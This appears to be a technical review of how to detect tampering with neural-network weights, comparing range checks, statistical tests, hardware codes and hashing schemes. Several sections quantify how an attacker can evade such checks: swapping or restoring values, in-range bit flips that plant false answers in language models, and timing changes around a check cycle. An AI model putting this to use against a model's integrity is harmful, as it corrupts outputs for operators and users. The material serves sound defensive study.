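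The two groups got different results from resetting an out-of-bounds activation to zero. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, this spoiled 3 of 5 answers from VGG16, an image classifier. Geissler and colleagues found that zeroing protected the same type of network against weight faults much better than Ranger's method did. For an operator who suspects an altered weight, reloading the model from a verified file is better than either method.

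### What tight activation bounds cost

Bounds from a sample can be too low for inputs outside it. With VGG16, fault-free activations exceeded Ranger's bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Lower bounds would catch smaller errors, but they also cut off more correct activations. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy on one of the steering networks. With the bounds at the largest activations in the sample, its average error without faults was 2.65 degrees, the same as with no bounds. Bounds that covered 99.9% of activations raised the error to 2.88 degrees, and bounds that covered 98% raised it to 4.88. But with the 99.9% bounds, the share of faults that threw the steering off by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%.

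That trade-off may be worthwhile for a program that only trims activations, but it would make an alarm useless. About one activation in a thousand exceeds a 99.9% bound, and a network computes many thousands of activations per input, so almost every input would set off the alarm. An alarm's bounds must be at least as high as the largest activation in normal use. Geissler and colleagues checked this by running their test images through the undamaged networks, and no alarm went off.

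For language models, even recording the bounds is hard. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) needed 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one A100 GPU, depending on the model and task. Operators also often lack a sample that resembles what their users will ask. When Sun and colleagues protected a question-answering model with bounds from unrelated datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81% even when no fault occurred. They tested only 50 questions, but the loss is in the same range as the damage from a random flip, which spoiled 0.92% to 3.03% of answers in unprotected models. On Llama2-7B, Ranger lowered the rate of wrong answers from exponent flips by only 0.28%.

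FT2 avoids the advance work by recording bounds while the model generates the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer. It then scales these bounds and applies them to the remaining tokens. This reduced silent wrong answers by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. Sun and colleagues designed it for brief faults in the arithmetic circuits. If a stored weight is already wrong when the model generates the first token, the bounds come from the altered model, and its later activations may fall within them. To detect altered weights, an operator needs bounds recorded when the model was known to be sound.

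### RangeGuard

RangeGuard, the 2026 design by Ko and colleagues, puts the range check into the memory hardware, using the 16 parity bits that GPUs already store with every 32-byte block. If a fault corrupts all of a 32-bit value, restoring the value exactly can take at least 64 parity bits. RangeGuard needs only 16 because it restores just the value's approximate magnitude.

For a block of eight 32-bit values, the procedure is as follows.

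1. When software writes the block, the memory controller sorts each value into one of 16 ranges and notes the range's number, a 4-bit range identifier.
2. The controller computes 16 parity bits from the eight identifiers, using a Reed–Solomon code, which corrects errors in groups of bits. It stores the parity bits with the data and discards the identifiers.
3. When software reads the block, the controller works out the identifiers again from the stored values and tests them against the parity bits.
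4. If one or two identifiers are wrong, the code recovers the correct ones. The controller then replaces each affected value with a fixed representative of its original range. If more than two are wrong, it normally reports an uncorrectable error.

This version can handle up to 64 wrong bits per block, because two 32-bit values can be completely corrupted. A second version uses 8-bit identifiers and can repair only one 32-bit value, but it does so more accurately because the ranges are narrower.

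BF16 values are half as long as FP32 values, so two of them share one identifier. In the version that repairs two identifiers, each BF16 value gets two bits, enough for four ranges. Ko and colleagues base the ranges on the exponent alone. Their example uses magnitudes below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. All weights in the layer that spans −0.5 to 0.5 then fall into the first range. Flipping one bit of 0.02 gives 16 possible values, and 15 of them also fall into the first range, so RangeGuard does not detect those flips. It does detect a flip of the top exponent bit, which turns 0.02 into 6.8 × 10³⁶, and it replaces the result with 0.5, the representative of the first range. The repaired weight is off by 0.48, which is more than after any of the undetected flips but far less than without the repair.

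Ko and colleagues ignore changes within a range because they consider them benign. Any number of these changes can pass without using either of the two corrections available per block, which leaves both for errors that could wreck the model's output.

Tests of the design simulated a mixture of memory faults in which almost 80% of the flipped bits came from 32-bit errors. The tests included 100 trials for each error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong.

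| Model | Error rate at which accuracy dropped sharply without protection | Highest error rate at which RangeGuard kept accuracy near normal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, about 16,000 bits are wrong in the billion weights of Llama-3.2-1B, and many more are wrong in its activations. In separate tests on single blocks, RangeGuard kept every 32-bit error within bounds. A conventional scheme modeled on HBM3 detected nearly all of these errors but corrected only 0.003% of them. When a fault corrupted a whole block, RangeGuard missed about 2 cases in 100,000.

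In a simulated GPU, RangeGuard lowered processing speed by 0.008%. It needs up to about 88,000 extra transistors, a negligible number for a modern GPU, but they must be built into the memory controller, so operators cannot add RangeGuard to GPUs they already own. The ranges must also suit the model. Accuracy fell sharply when Ko and colleagues assumed the values were much more or much less spread out than they were.

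RangeGuard is less informative than ordinary ECC for an operator who wants to know whether anything has changed. It misses most single bit flips, which ordinary ECC would repair and count, so an administrator who watches the error count for signs of a Rowhammer attack would lose much of the evidence. The memory controller can apply ordinary ECC to selected regions, but those regions then lose RangeGuard's protection against large errors. Neither RangeGuard nor ordinary ECC detects a weight that an intruder replaced through a normal write, however large the new value is.

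### Large changes and harmful changes

All these methods rely on the assumption that harmful changes are large. Chen and colleagues justify this by observing that many operations in a network are monotonic, meaning their output only rises, or only falls, as the input grows. A larger input error therefore tends to produce a larger output error. An error must be large at the end of the calculation to change the network's answer, so it was probably large where it began.

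They present this as an approximation, and their argument follows a single error through the network. It doesn't rule out damage from many small errors that add up, or from a modest change to an unusually important weight. Abumandour's results include the second kind, since almost 8% of the weights in DS-CNN had an in-range bit flip that reduced the network's accuracy by at least 10%. If each of those weights has only one such bit, a random flip would hit one of these bits about once in 400 tries, but a tamperer can search for them.

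## Why in-range changes pass

A range check applies the same two bounds to every weight in a layer, regardless of the weight's position. More refined tests, which compare a layer's mean or histogram (a count of how often each value occurs) with a record, also ignore position. But the network's output depends on where each value is, because each weight multiplies one particular input.

Suppose a layer computes one of its outputs as 0.3a − 0.2b from inputs a and b. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output is 0.3. Swapping the two weights changes the formula to −0.2a + 0.3b, and the same input gives −0.2. The next layer then receives a negative number instead of a positive one, but the minimum, maximum, mean and histogram of the weights stay the same.

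Some tests of weight values let a tamperer change more than others do before raising an alarm. The calculations below use the same 4,096-by-4,096 layer, with n = 16,777,216 weights between −0.5 and 0.5. They assume the weights have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, so most lie within 0.02 of zero.

### The smallest and largest weight

A check that every weight lies in the range from −0.5 to 0.5 lets a tamperer replace each weight with any of 32,258 BF16 bit patterns, almost half of the 65,536 possible. Even a layer of all zeros would pass. An operator can catch the all-zero layer by also requiring the recorded minimum and maximum to be present, but this protects only the two most extreme weights out of nearly 17 million.

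The check can reject even fewer values when weights are stored as 8-bit integers. If the scale factor maps 0.5 to 127, then −0.5 becomes −127, and only −128 falls outside the range, so 255 of the 256 codes pass. If the layer's lowest weight is −0.4 instead, the bounds are −102 and 127, and 230 codes (90%) pass.

Some quantization schemes remove even that remainder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, describe a simple one that converts a weight w to the integer

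code = round((w − min) / Δ)

where min is the smallest weight and Δ is the width of the range divided by the number of steps. The smallest weight gets code 0 and the largest gets the highest code. If that is also the highest number the format can store, every possible integer is in range and the check can never raise an alarm.

### The mean and the standard deviation

An operator could also test whether the layer's mean has shifted. The most one weight can move is the full width of the range, from −0.5 to 0.5, which shifts the mean by

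1 / 16,777,216 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

An operator who knows only what such layers usually look like has to allow for sampling error, the typical difference between the mean of n weights and the mean of the distribution they come from. Here it is

0.02 / √16,777,216 = 0.02 / 4,096 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁶

That is about 80 times the largest shift a single weight can cause. If the alarm goes off at two sampling errors, a tamperer would have to move at least 164 weights across the entire range in the same direction to trigger it. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a careful tamperer could alter any number of weights without shifting the mean.

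The standard deviation is more sensitive to outliers because it depends on the squares of the weights. Moving one weight from 0 to 0.5 raises the mean square by 0.25/n, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. For normally distributed weights, the sampling error of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.02² × √(2/n), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is about nine times as large. Real layers often have more extreme weights than a normal distribution, which makes the sampling error larger. Reversing a weight's sign doesn't change its square, so the mean square stays the same.

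### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares entire distributions. For every value x, the program computes F(x), the share of the layer's weights that are no larger than x, and compares it with the same share in a reference distribution. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose the reference is the layer's own recorded distribution, so D starts at zero. If one weight rises from 0.02 to 0.32, F(x) falls by 1/n for every x from 0.02 up to 0.32 and stays the same elsewhere. Changing k weights can therefore raise D to at most k/n.

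For samples of more than 35, the standard table *Critical Values of D in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test (One Sample)* (1986) gives a 5% threshold of 1.36/√n. The test raises an alarm only if k/n exceeds this threshold, so k must exceed 1.36 × √n. In the example layer, that is 1.36 × 4,096, or about 5,600 weights. A tamperer can therefore set 0.03% of the layer's weights to any in-range values without triggering an alarm.

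| Weights tested together | Changes that always stay below the 5% threshold | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 262,144 (a 512-by-512 layer) | About 700 | 0.27% |
| 16,777,216 (a 4,096-by-4,096 layer) | About 5,600 | 0.03% |
| 8 billion (a whole model) | About 122,000 | 0.0015% |

Testing more weights at once lets the test detect changes to a smaller share of them, but it also misses a larger number of changes. The number matters more than the share because one altered weight may be enough to damage a model.

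These figures are minimums, because k changes raise D by the full k/n only if they all move weights past the same value in the same direction. If a tamperer flips the signs of equal numbers of positive and negative weights of similar sizes, D stays near zero however many weights change.

The threshold is also too low for routine use, because it is meant to flag 5% of samples that come from the reference distribution. A language model with 7 or 8 billion weights commonly has 224 large weight matrices (32 blocks of seven), and about 11 of them would set off an alarm if the reference only described typical weights. At the 1% level the multiplier rises to 1.63, which lets about 6,700 changes through. If the operator instead compares the layer with an equally large one from a related model, both samples contribute random variation, and the two-sample formula from the website Real Statistics raises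 the 5% limit to almost 7,900 changes.

### The same values in a different order

A tamperer who only rearranges the weights passes all these tests, no matter how many weights move, because the sorted list of values stays the same, and so do the minimum, mean, standard deviation and D. Some rearrangements are harmless. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A random shuffle would almost certainly ruin a trained network, but a suitable order can give it an entirely different ability.

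Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to perform two tasks. In their normal order, the weights formed a network that performed a public task. When someone with a secret key rearranged the weights within each layer, the same numbers formed a second network that performed another task. The networks were ResNet-50 image classifiers, and the tasks included classifying small photographs from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10, which has 10 kinds of object, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Networks trained on one task alone reached 93.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.22% on CIFAR-100. A network that shared its weights between the two tasks reached 92.84% and 69.57%.

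Those results come from a version that did not need separately stored statistics for each order. The main version did slightly better, but it kept an extra set of normalization parameters for every key, which an inspector could notice. With four tasks in one set of weights, the version without separate statistics still scored 90.04% on CIFAR-10 and 65.81% on CIFAR-100.

A second experiment is more relevant to range checks because it used networks with nothing hidden in them. Guo, Wu and Weinberger took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. The same method gave 91.46% with weights from a network trained on house numbers and 89.51% with weights from one trained on German traffic signs. Apparently, the weights in these networks have such similar values that the networks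 differ mostly in how those values are ordered.

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, reached a similar conclusion by starting with random weights and training networks only by reordering them, without changing their values. Their network for recognizing handwritten digits had about 325,000 weights, which the method could arrange in roughly 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. It misclassified about 0.24% of digits, slightly fewer than the same network trained in the usual way. On photographs, which are harder to classify, ordinary training was usually a little better, so the exact values do contribute something. Qiu and Suda tested only small image datasets and limited their claims to classification.

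There is also a mathematical result for a simple case. Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024), in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, considered a network with one input x and one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ [pₖ ReLU(x − bₖ) + qₖ ReLU(bₖ − x)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The values bₖ are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the coefficients pₖ and qₖ are the fixed numbers +bₖ and −bₖ in some order. Cai and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, and any error tolerance, putting the coefficients of a wide enough network of this kind in the right order brings it within the tolerance at every point. Order alone can therefore determine what such a network computes. The theorem shows only that a suitable order exists, and the network may have to be very wide. It does not cover today's large multilayer networks.

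Reordering a layer rewrites most of its weights, so a tamperer needs write access to the file or the memory. A Rowhammer attack flips far fewer bits, so the tamperer has to find individual weights where a change makes an unusually large difference.

### One weight among billions

Changing a single weight to an in-range value can ruin a language model. Yu and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, which is well within the range of a normal layer. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and it produced gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model, average accuracy fell only to 69.22%. Some of those 7,000 were larger than the single weight, so a test based on the size or number of changes would rate the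 less harmful change as the worse one.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). In five of the models, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. An operator who measured only accuracy on that test would have underestimated the damage.

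Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights chosen for their size in the other five models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but these models may have critical weights that are not among their largest, which this test would miss. The result still shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Bounds on activations may also miss a change like this. Such bounds caught random flips in image classifiers because the flips produced numbers that were too large. The critical weight in Llama-7B normally creates one very large activation, and zeroing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%, which an upper bound cannot detect. Since this activation normally has the same size and position whatever the prompt, an operator could also set a lower bound for it. That would protect only one known weight, and restoring the activation by hand recovered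 only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight evidently affects the model in other ways too.

### Experiments with bit flips kept in range

Several research groups have searched for the most damaging bit flips that keep every altered weight within the original range. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) tested two networks that recognize handwritten digits, a large VGG image classifier and a small network with 50,000 weights. They measured the loss of accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so a network with a loss of about 0.9 is about as accurate as random guessing among the ten digits.

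| Bits flipped | VGG, any value allowed | VGG, in range only | Small network, any value allowed | Small network, in range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 35 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 140 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On these networks, a range check would be worth having because it would force a tamperer to make about 70 flips instead of one, which matters if each flip is hard to produce. With 70 in-range flips, the loss in the VGG network ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, depending on the search settings.

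Large language models were more fragile. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on MMLU, which has four choices per question, and SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. It counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. Each altered weight had to stay between the smallest and largest weights of its layer.

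In BF16, one bit flip was enough to reduce accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and test. The quantization program used for the 8-bit models keeps small blocks, such as biases, in a floating-point format. One flip again succeeded in every case when the search included those blocks, but in only 11 of 14 cases when it was limited to the 8-bit integers. The other three cases took three to seven flips.

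These results fit the finding that random flips seldom do much harm. In the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B, *SBFA* reports 52 bits that could each push the MMLU score below chance if flipped. The model has about 128 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 52 about once in 2.5 billion tries. There may be more such bits, since the search evaluated only its 100 most promising candidates in each round.

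Guarding the most vulnerable part of a model doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers excluded the component of Llama-3.1-8B that contained many of the critical bits, they still found 18 elsewhere.

Chosen changes also did more damage than random ones in a test on a robot. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The unaltered model completed its task in 14 of 20 attempts. With 100 random flips it succeeded in 16, a difference well within chance, but with 100 chosen flips it failed all 20. The researchers changed the weights in software, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could produce exactly those flips through faulty memory.

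A model that fails at everything soon attracts attention. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change only selected answers. They targeted questions about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain, using three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, in BF16 and 8-bit form. Between 3 and 14 in-range flips were enough to make a model name a later president, such as John Adams, and the wrong mountain, Chimborazo. Invented answers unrelated to the questions were harder to plant and took up to 32 flips in Qwen3-8B.

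The effect on the models' other abilities is less clear, because the main results do not include the untouched models' scores. Comparing altered versions gives a minimum loss. Qwen3-8B scored 0.76 on a reading test and 0.48 on a trivia test after the 4 flips that planted plausible wrong answers, and 0.52 and 0.32 after the 32 flips for invented answers. Unless the 4 flips improved the model's scores, the 32 flips lowered its reading score by at least 0.24 and its trivia score by at least 0.16.

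### Whether these changes are really stealthy

All three bit-flip studies use the minimum and maximum as their range rule, but staying within that range is only one part of avoiding detection. Levy and colleagues say their changes preserve the overall distribution of the weights, and *SBFA* calls a flip "sneaky" if the new value stays within the layer's range. Neither study ran a detector. The changes pass a minimum-and-maximum check by construction, so no experiment was needed for that check. Whether they pass other tests of values depends on how many weights changed and how the operator groups the weights.

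In the network with 50,000 weights, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of all the weights together can never detect up to about 300 changes, and Levy and colleagues flipped only 140. But the limit for a layer with 1,000 weights is about 43, so testing each layer separately could detect the flips if most of them were in one small layer. A single flip in a language model is far below the limit for any layer of realistic size.

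Another reason for the range rule is that it helps keep the model running. A weight of 10³⁶ may cause infinities or invalid values that stop the program. In one comparison in *SBFA*, an older search method without the rule had to stop after four flips because of a numerical error, with accuracy still at 73%. With the rule, the same method brought accuracy down to 1% after 13 flips. *TFL* adopts the rule for run-time stability and reports that a method without it crashed all three models at the first flip. A tamperer who wants the model to keep running therefore has good reason to stay in range even if there is no range check.

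The single-flip attacks in *SBFA* would still be easy to notice. A model that guesses on MMLU scores about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that it has mostly stopped producing usable answers. *TFL*, by the same researchers, states that users can easily detect this kind of failure. Even a few fixed test questions would reveal it, but they might miss two wrong facts about presidents and mountains unless one of the questions covered them.

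*SBFA* also favors the attacker by reporting the best score from three runs. This exaggerates what a typical search achieves, but a tamperer with a copy of the model can also repeat the search and use the best result. Each score comes from only 100 examples, but the sampling error of around 5 percentage points is too small to explain a fall from 70% to zero. Flips chosen with MMLU also lowered scores on other tests. On grade-school mathematics, two models fell from 23% and 62% to zero. On a multiple-choice science test, the same models still scored 32% and 41%, somewhat above chance. All three studies assume that the tamperer knows the weights, which is realistic for any model whose weights anyone can download.

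### Tighter bounds, exact histograms and hashes

Separate bounds for each channel limit how far a weight can move. If the 4,096 weights of a channel follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest is usually around 0.07. The largest in-range change then falls from 1 to about 0.15. This rules out many damaging changes, but some pass however tight the bounds are. A weight that becomes zero passes whenever the channel contains both positive and negative weights, and a weight that changes sign passes whenever the bounds are symmetrical around zero.

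Separate bounds for each channel would add little in some layers, because the channels' weights are distributed so similarly. Qiu and Suda found almost identical distributions in all 4,096 neurons of one VGG16 layer. Their training method also reorders weights only within each neuron, so it can turn a useless network into an accurate one without changing any channel's bounds or even its histogram.

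An exact histogram is a much stronger check than any of the statistical tests. The operator counts how often each of the 65,536 BF16 patterns occurs in the untouched layer and later checks that the counts are identical. Intact weights always give the same counts, so there is no sampling error. If one weight changes from 0.0195 to 0.0197, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, which is enough to raise an alarm. The check would detect the zeroed weight in Llama-7B and each single flip in *SBFA*.

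To get past a check on how often each value occurs, a tamperer has to restore the counts. After changing a 0.3 to −0.3, for example, the tamperer could change a −0.3 elsewhere to 0.3. This at least doubles the number of changes, but suitable weights for the second change are easy to find in a large layer. 8-bit integers have only 256 possible values, so each occurs about 65,000 times on average in a layer of 16.8 million weights. RangeGuard has a similar weakness because it treats all values within one of its broad ranges as equal.

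The operator could keep a separate histogram for each channel, or for smaller groups, so that a tamperer has fewer weights to swap. Smaller groups require the operator to store more counts. With one weight in each group, the histograms amount to a full copy of the layer.

A cryptographic hash depends on the order of the weights as well as their values, because the program reads them in sequence. Swapping two unequal weights therefore changes the hash as surely as altering one.

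| Record kept for a 4,096-by-4,096 BF16 layer | Size | One weight changes to another in-range value | Two unequal weights trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 4 bytes | Missed | Missed |
| Exact histogram, 4 bytes per count | 262,144 bytes | Detected | Missed |
| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | Detected | Detected |
| Full copy | 33,554,432 bytes | Detected | Detected |

The histogram takes up 8,192 times as much space as the hash and detects less. Both require the program to read every weight. The histogram's one advantage is showing which values appeared or disappeared, which may help someone investigate a fault. An operator who wants to locate the change can hash the layer in small blocks instead.

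Some checks that run while the model is in use examine the stored bits, as a hash does, without judging whether a value is plausible. *SANAI* (2026) embeds error-correcting codes in the weights. In all 20 trials on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, it detected and repaired between 1 and 100 bit flips and raised no false alarms.

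## Checking weights in memory while the model runs

Hashing a weight file catches changes made before loading, but the weights may then stay in memory for weeks. To check them there, a program computes a short code for each block of weights while the model is known to be unaltered, and stores the codes somewhere safe. Later it recomputes the codes from memory. If a recomputed code differs from the stored one, that block has changed.

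A cryptographic hash detects any change to the weights, just as in a file check, so staying in range gives a tamperer no advantage. Unusual inputs cannot cause false alarms, because the codes are computed only from the weights. The main obstacle is overhead, because the check has to keep rereading weights that the model is also using. Early designs saved time by using very short codes or by checking only some layers.

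### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed a check for image classifiers with 8-bit integer weights. They first studied the attack they wanted to stop, which searches for the most damaging bit flips. In 100 runs of ten flips each, the attack flipped the top bit of a weight 913 times out of 1,000 in ResNet-18 and all 1,000 times in the smaller ResNet-20. Flipping that bit changes the integer by exactly 128, up or down, so RADAR concentrates on changes of that size.

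1. The program divides each layer into groups, with 512 weights per group in ResNet-18. It picks the members of a group from scattered positions at a secret spacing.
2. It reverses the signs of some weights in the calculation, following a secret 16-bit key.
3. It adds up the group to get a sum M. It then divides M by 256 and by 128, rounds both results down, and records whether each is odd (1) or even (0).
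4. It stores these two bits in memory on the processor chip, which the attacker is assumed to be unable to reach.
5. Whenever the processor fetches the weights from main memory, the program recomputes the two bits and compares them with the stored ones.
6. If they differ, it sets every weight in the group to zero and lets the calculation continue.

A group of four weights, 20, −5, −12 and 33, shows what the two bits catch. The example leaves out the key.

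| Change | Sum M | M/256 odd? | M/128 odd? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| −5 becomes 123 | 164 | 0 | 1 | Alarm |
| −5 becomes 123 and −12 becomes 116 | 292 | 1 | 0 | Alarm |
| −5 becomes 123 and 20 becomes −108 | 36 | 0 | 0 | Missed |
| 20 becomes 21 | 37 | 0 | 0 | Missed |

The M/128 bit works as a parity check. Every flip of a top bit switches it, so it catches any odd number of such flips in a group. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which switches the other bit. Two flips in opposite directions leave the sum unchanged and escape detection. Four flips in the same direction also escape, because they change the sum by 512, which leaves both bits as they were.

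Some pairs of changes still cancel, but the key hides which ones. Reversing the sign of one weight in a pair makes changes that would have canceled add up, and changes that would have added up cancel. For a tamperer who doesn't know the key, any given pair has roughly even odds of canceling. The secret spacing also hides which weights share a group.

Unlike a hash, RADAR is more likely to miss a small change than a large one. If a weight changes by less than 128, the code changes only when the sum crosses a multiple of 128. For a change of d, the chance of this is about d/128, so a flip of the lowest bit goes undetected more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues accept these misses because an attacker restricted to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips in ResNet-20 to do as much damage as 10 flips of the highest bit. Adding a third bit to the code also catches flips of the second-highest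 bit.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips, and detecting one is enough to raise an alarm. The flips had lowered accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 60.69%. Groups of 128 gave 66.33% but required four times as many codes. The paper's abstract gives the recovered accuracy as above 69%, but its detailed results do not support that figure.

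The basic check added 0.58% to the running time in a simulation of a small Arm processor. Scattering the groups, which the 9.6 figure relies on, raised this to 1.83%. A standard 13-bit checksum for each group would catch any one or two flips, but it added 9.7%.

### HASHTAG: one byte for each layer

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used a Pearson hash, which reduces a whole layer to one byte. It needs a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the program processes the layer's bytes x₁, x₂ and so on:

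hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ]

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The last value of h is the hash. The operator also chooses a secret order in which the program reads the weights.

A change to a single byte always alters the hash. Suppose only byte m changes. The value of h just before it is the same as in the untouched layer, so combining that value with a different byte gives a different result. Each number occurs only once in T, so looking up the two different results gives two different values of h. Every later step combines both values with the same unchanged byte, which keeps them different, and the table lookup also keeps them different, so the final hashes differ.

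If a second byte n changes as well, the hashes can come back together. This happens only if

hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ = h′ₙ₋₁ ⊕ x′ₙ

where the primes mark values from the altered layer. Exactly one of the 256 possible values of x′ₙ satisfies this equation. If the new byte is effectively random, the change escapes with a probability of about 1/256, or 0.4%. The same figure applies to larger numbers of changes, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed it by simulation for 2 to 16 changed bytes.

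The paper then gives (1/256)ᴸ as a lower bound on the detection rate, where L is the number of layers in which several weights changed. This is instead the probability of missing the attack, because the hashes of all L layers must match by chance for the attack to go undetected. For two such layers, the miss probability is about 0.0015% and the detection rate is 99.9985%, provided the program checks both layers.

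HASHTAG is guaranteed to detect a change to a single byte, which is one weight in an 8-bit model. A BF16 weight takes up two bytes. HASHTAG would still catch any single-bit flip in such a weight, but replacing the whole weight could change both bytes and escape detection about once in 256 times.

HASHTAG saves time by checking only the layers where changes are likely to do the most harm. On six image classifiers, checking one to five layers detected every simulated attack and added at most 1.8 milliseconds. MobileNetV2 needed checks on five of its 53 layers, so a change confined to the other 48 would never raise an alarm. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are checked, but they tested a standard attack that does not try to avoid those layers.

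### The cost of checking every weight

In *ModelShield* (2021), Guo, Liu and colleagues hashed every layer of three image classifiers on a GPU each time the model processed an image. SHA-256 added 168% to the running time of ResNet-20, 380% to that of MobileNetV2 and 781% to that of VGG-11. The paper's summary gives a slowdown of up to 7 times, but the VGG-11 measurements imply almost 9.

They made two changes. First, they replaced SHA-256 with xxHash, a fast hash that is not cryptographic. Second, they split each layer into chunks, which the GPU hashes simultaneously before hashing the results together. If a layer has n blocks and the program divides them into c chunks, the time is proportional to

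(n/c − 1) + (c − 1)

which is smallest when c = √n. The largest layer of VGG-11 has 2,359,296 weights. At one byte per weight, that is 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. With 192 chunks of 192 blocks, the GPU needs 382 steps one after another instead of 36,863. The two changes together reduced the added time to less than 2% on all three networks.

Language models are harder to check without slowing them down. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran their own version of RADAR on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with four language models. The check added 2.2% to 4.9% to the running time while the models read a prompt. It added between 0% and 131% while they generated an answer one token at a time, and the two largest models slowed the most. When a model reads a prompt, it uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so the arithmetic takes most of the time. When it generates a token, it does little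 arithmetic with each weight and spends most of the time fetching weights from memory. A separate check that fetches them all again can double that time.

An accelerator could avoid the second fetch by checking the weights as they arrive. *SILK* (2026) proposes this for models stored in very few bits, with the check codes hidden in the least significant bits of the weights. The accelerator starts calculating before the check finishes, but treats the results as provisional until then. Dividing the weights into larger segments requires fewer codes, but each check then covers more data.

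Codes for the weights do not protect the key–value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. A server can reuse these results for many requests that begin with the same text, so one corrupted block can spoil many answers. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block when it is complete and again each time it is reused. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the model's weights.

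### Checking one percent at a time

An operator can also spread out the work by checking a small part of the model at a time. A 16 GB model consists of about 15,259 blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). Suppose the program checks 1% of them, or 153 blocks, after every generated token, and a single block contains an altered weight.

If the program picks blocks at random each time, it misses the altered block with a probability of 0.99 per pass. The chance of having found it after k passes is

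1 − 0.99ᵏ

If the program checks a random 1% of the blocks on each pass, its chance of finding a changed block is 63% after 100 passes and reaches 99% only after 459, because it rechecks some blocks before it has checked others. A better method is to shuffle the list of blocks, check all of them in that order, and then shuffle again. The program then finds any change that was present at the start of a cycle within 100 passes. If someone alters a block just after it is checked, the program may not find the change until the end of the next cycle, up to 199 passes later.

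A fixed order would shorten that worst case to 100 passes, but a tamperer who learned the order could alter a block right after its check and restore it before the next one. Shuffling makes this risky but still possible. Random picks and a shuffled cycle each have about a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts only 10 passes.

Gan and Ghodsi put the memory bandwidth of modern GPUs at more than 700 GB per second. At that speed, reading all 16 GB takes 23 milliseconds, and reading 1% takes 0.23 milliseconds. If the model generates a token every 23 milliseconds, the shuffled cycle covers all the weights in 2.3 seconds, while random picks need more than 10 seconds to reach 99%. These figures exclude the time to compute the hashes. The model may also send a user dozens of wrong words before the alarm, so an operator who needs to prevent this should hold each answer until a full cycle finishes.

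### Protecting the codes and the checking program

RADAR and HASHTAG assume that the stored codes and secrets are in on-chip memory. RADAR's codes for ResNet-18 take up only 5.6 KB. SHA-256 hashes for the 15,259 blocks above take up about 490 KB, which may be too much for protected memory. In that case, the program can store the list of hashes elsewhere and keep only a 32-byte hash of the whole list in protected memory.

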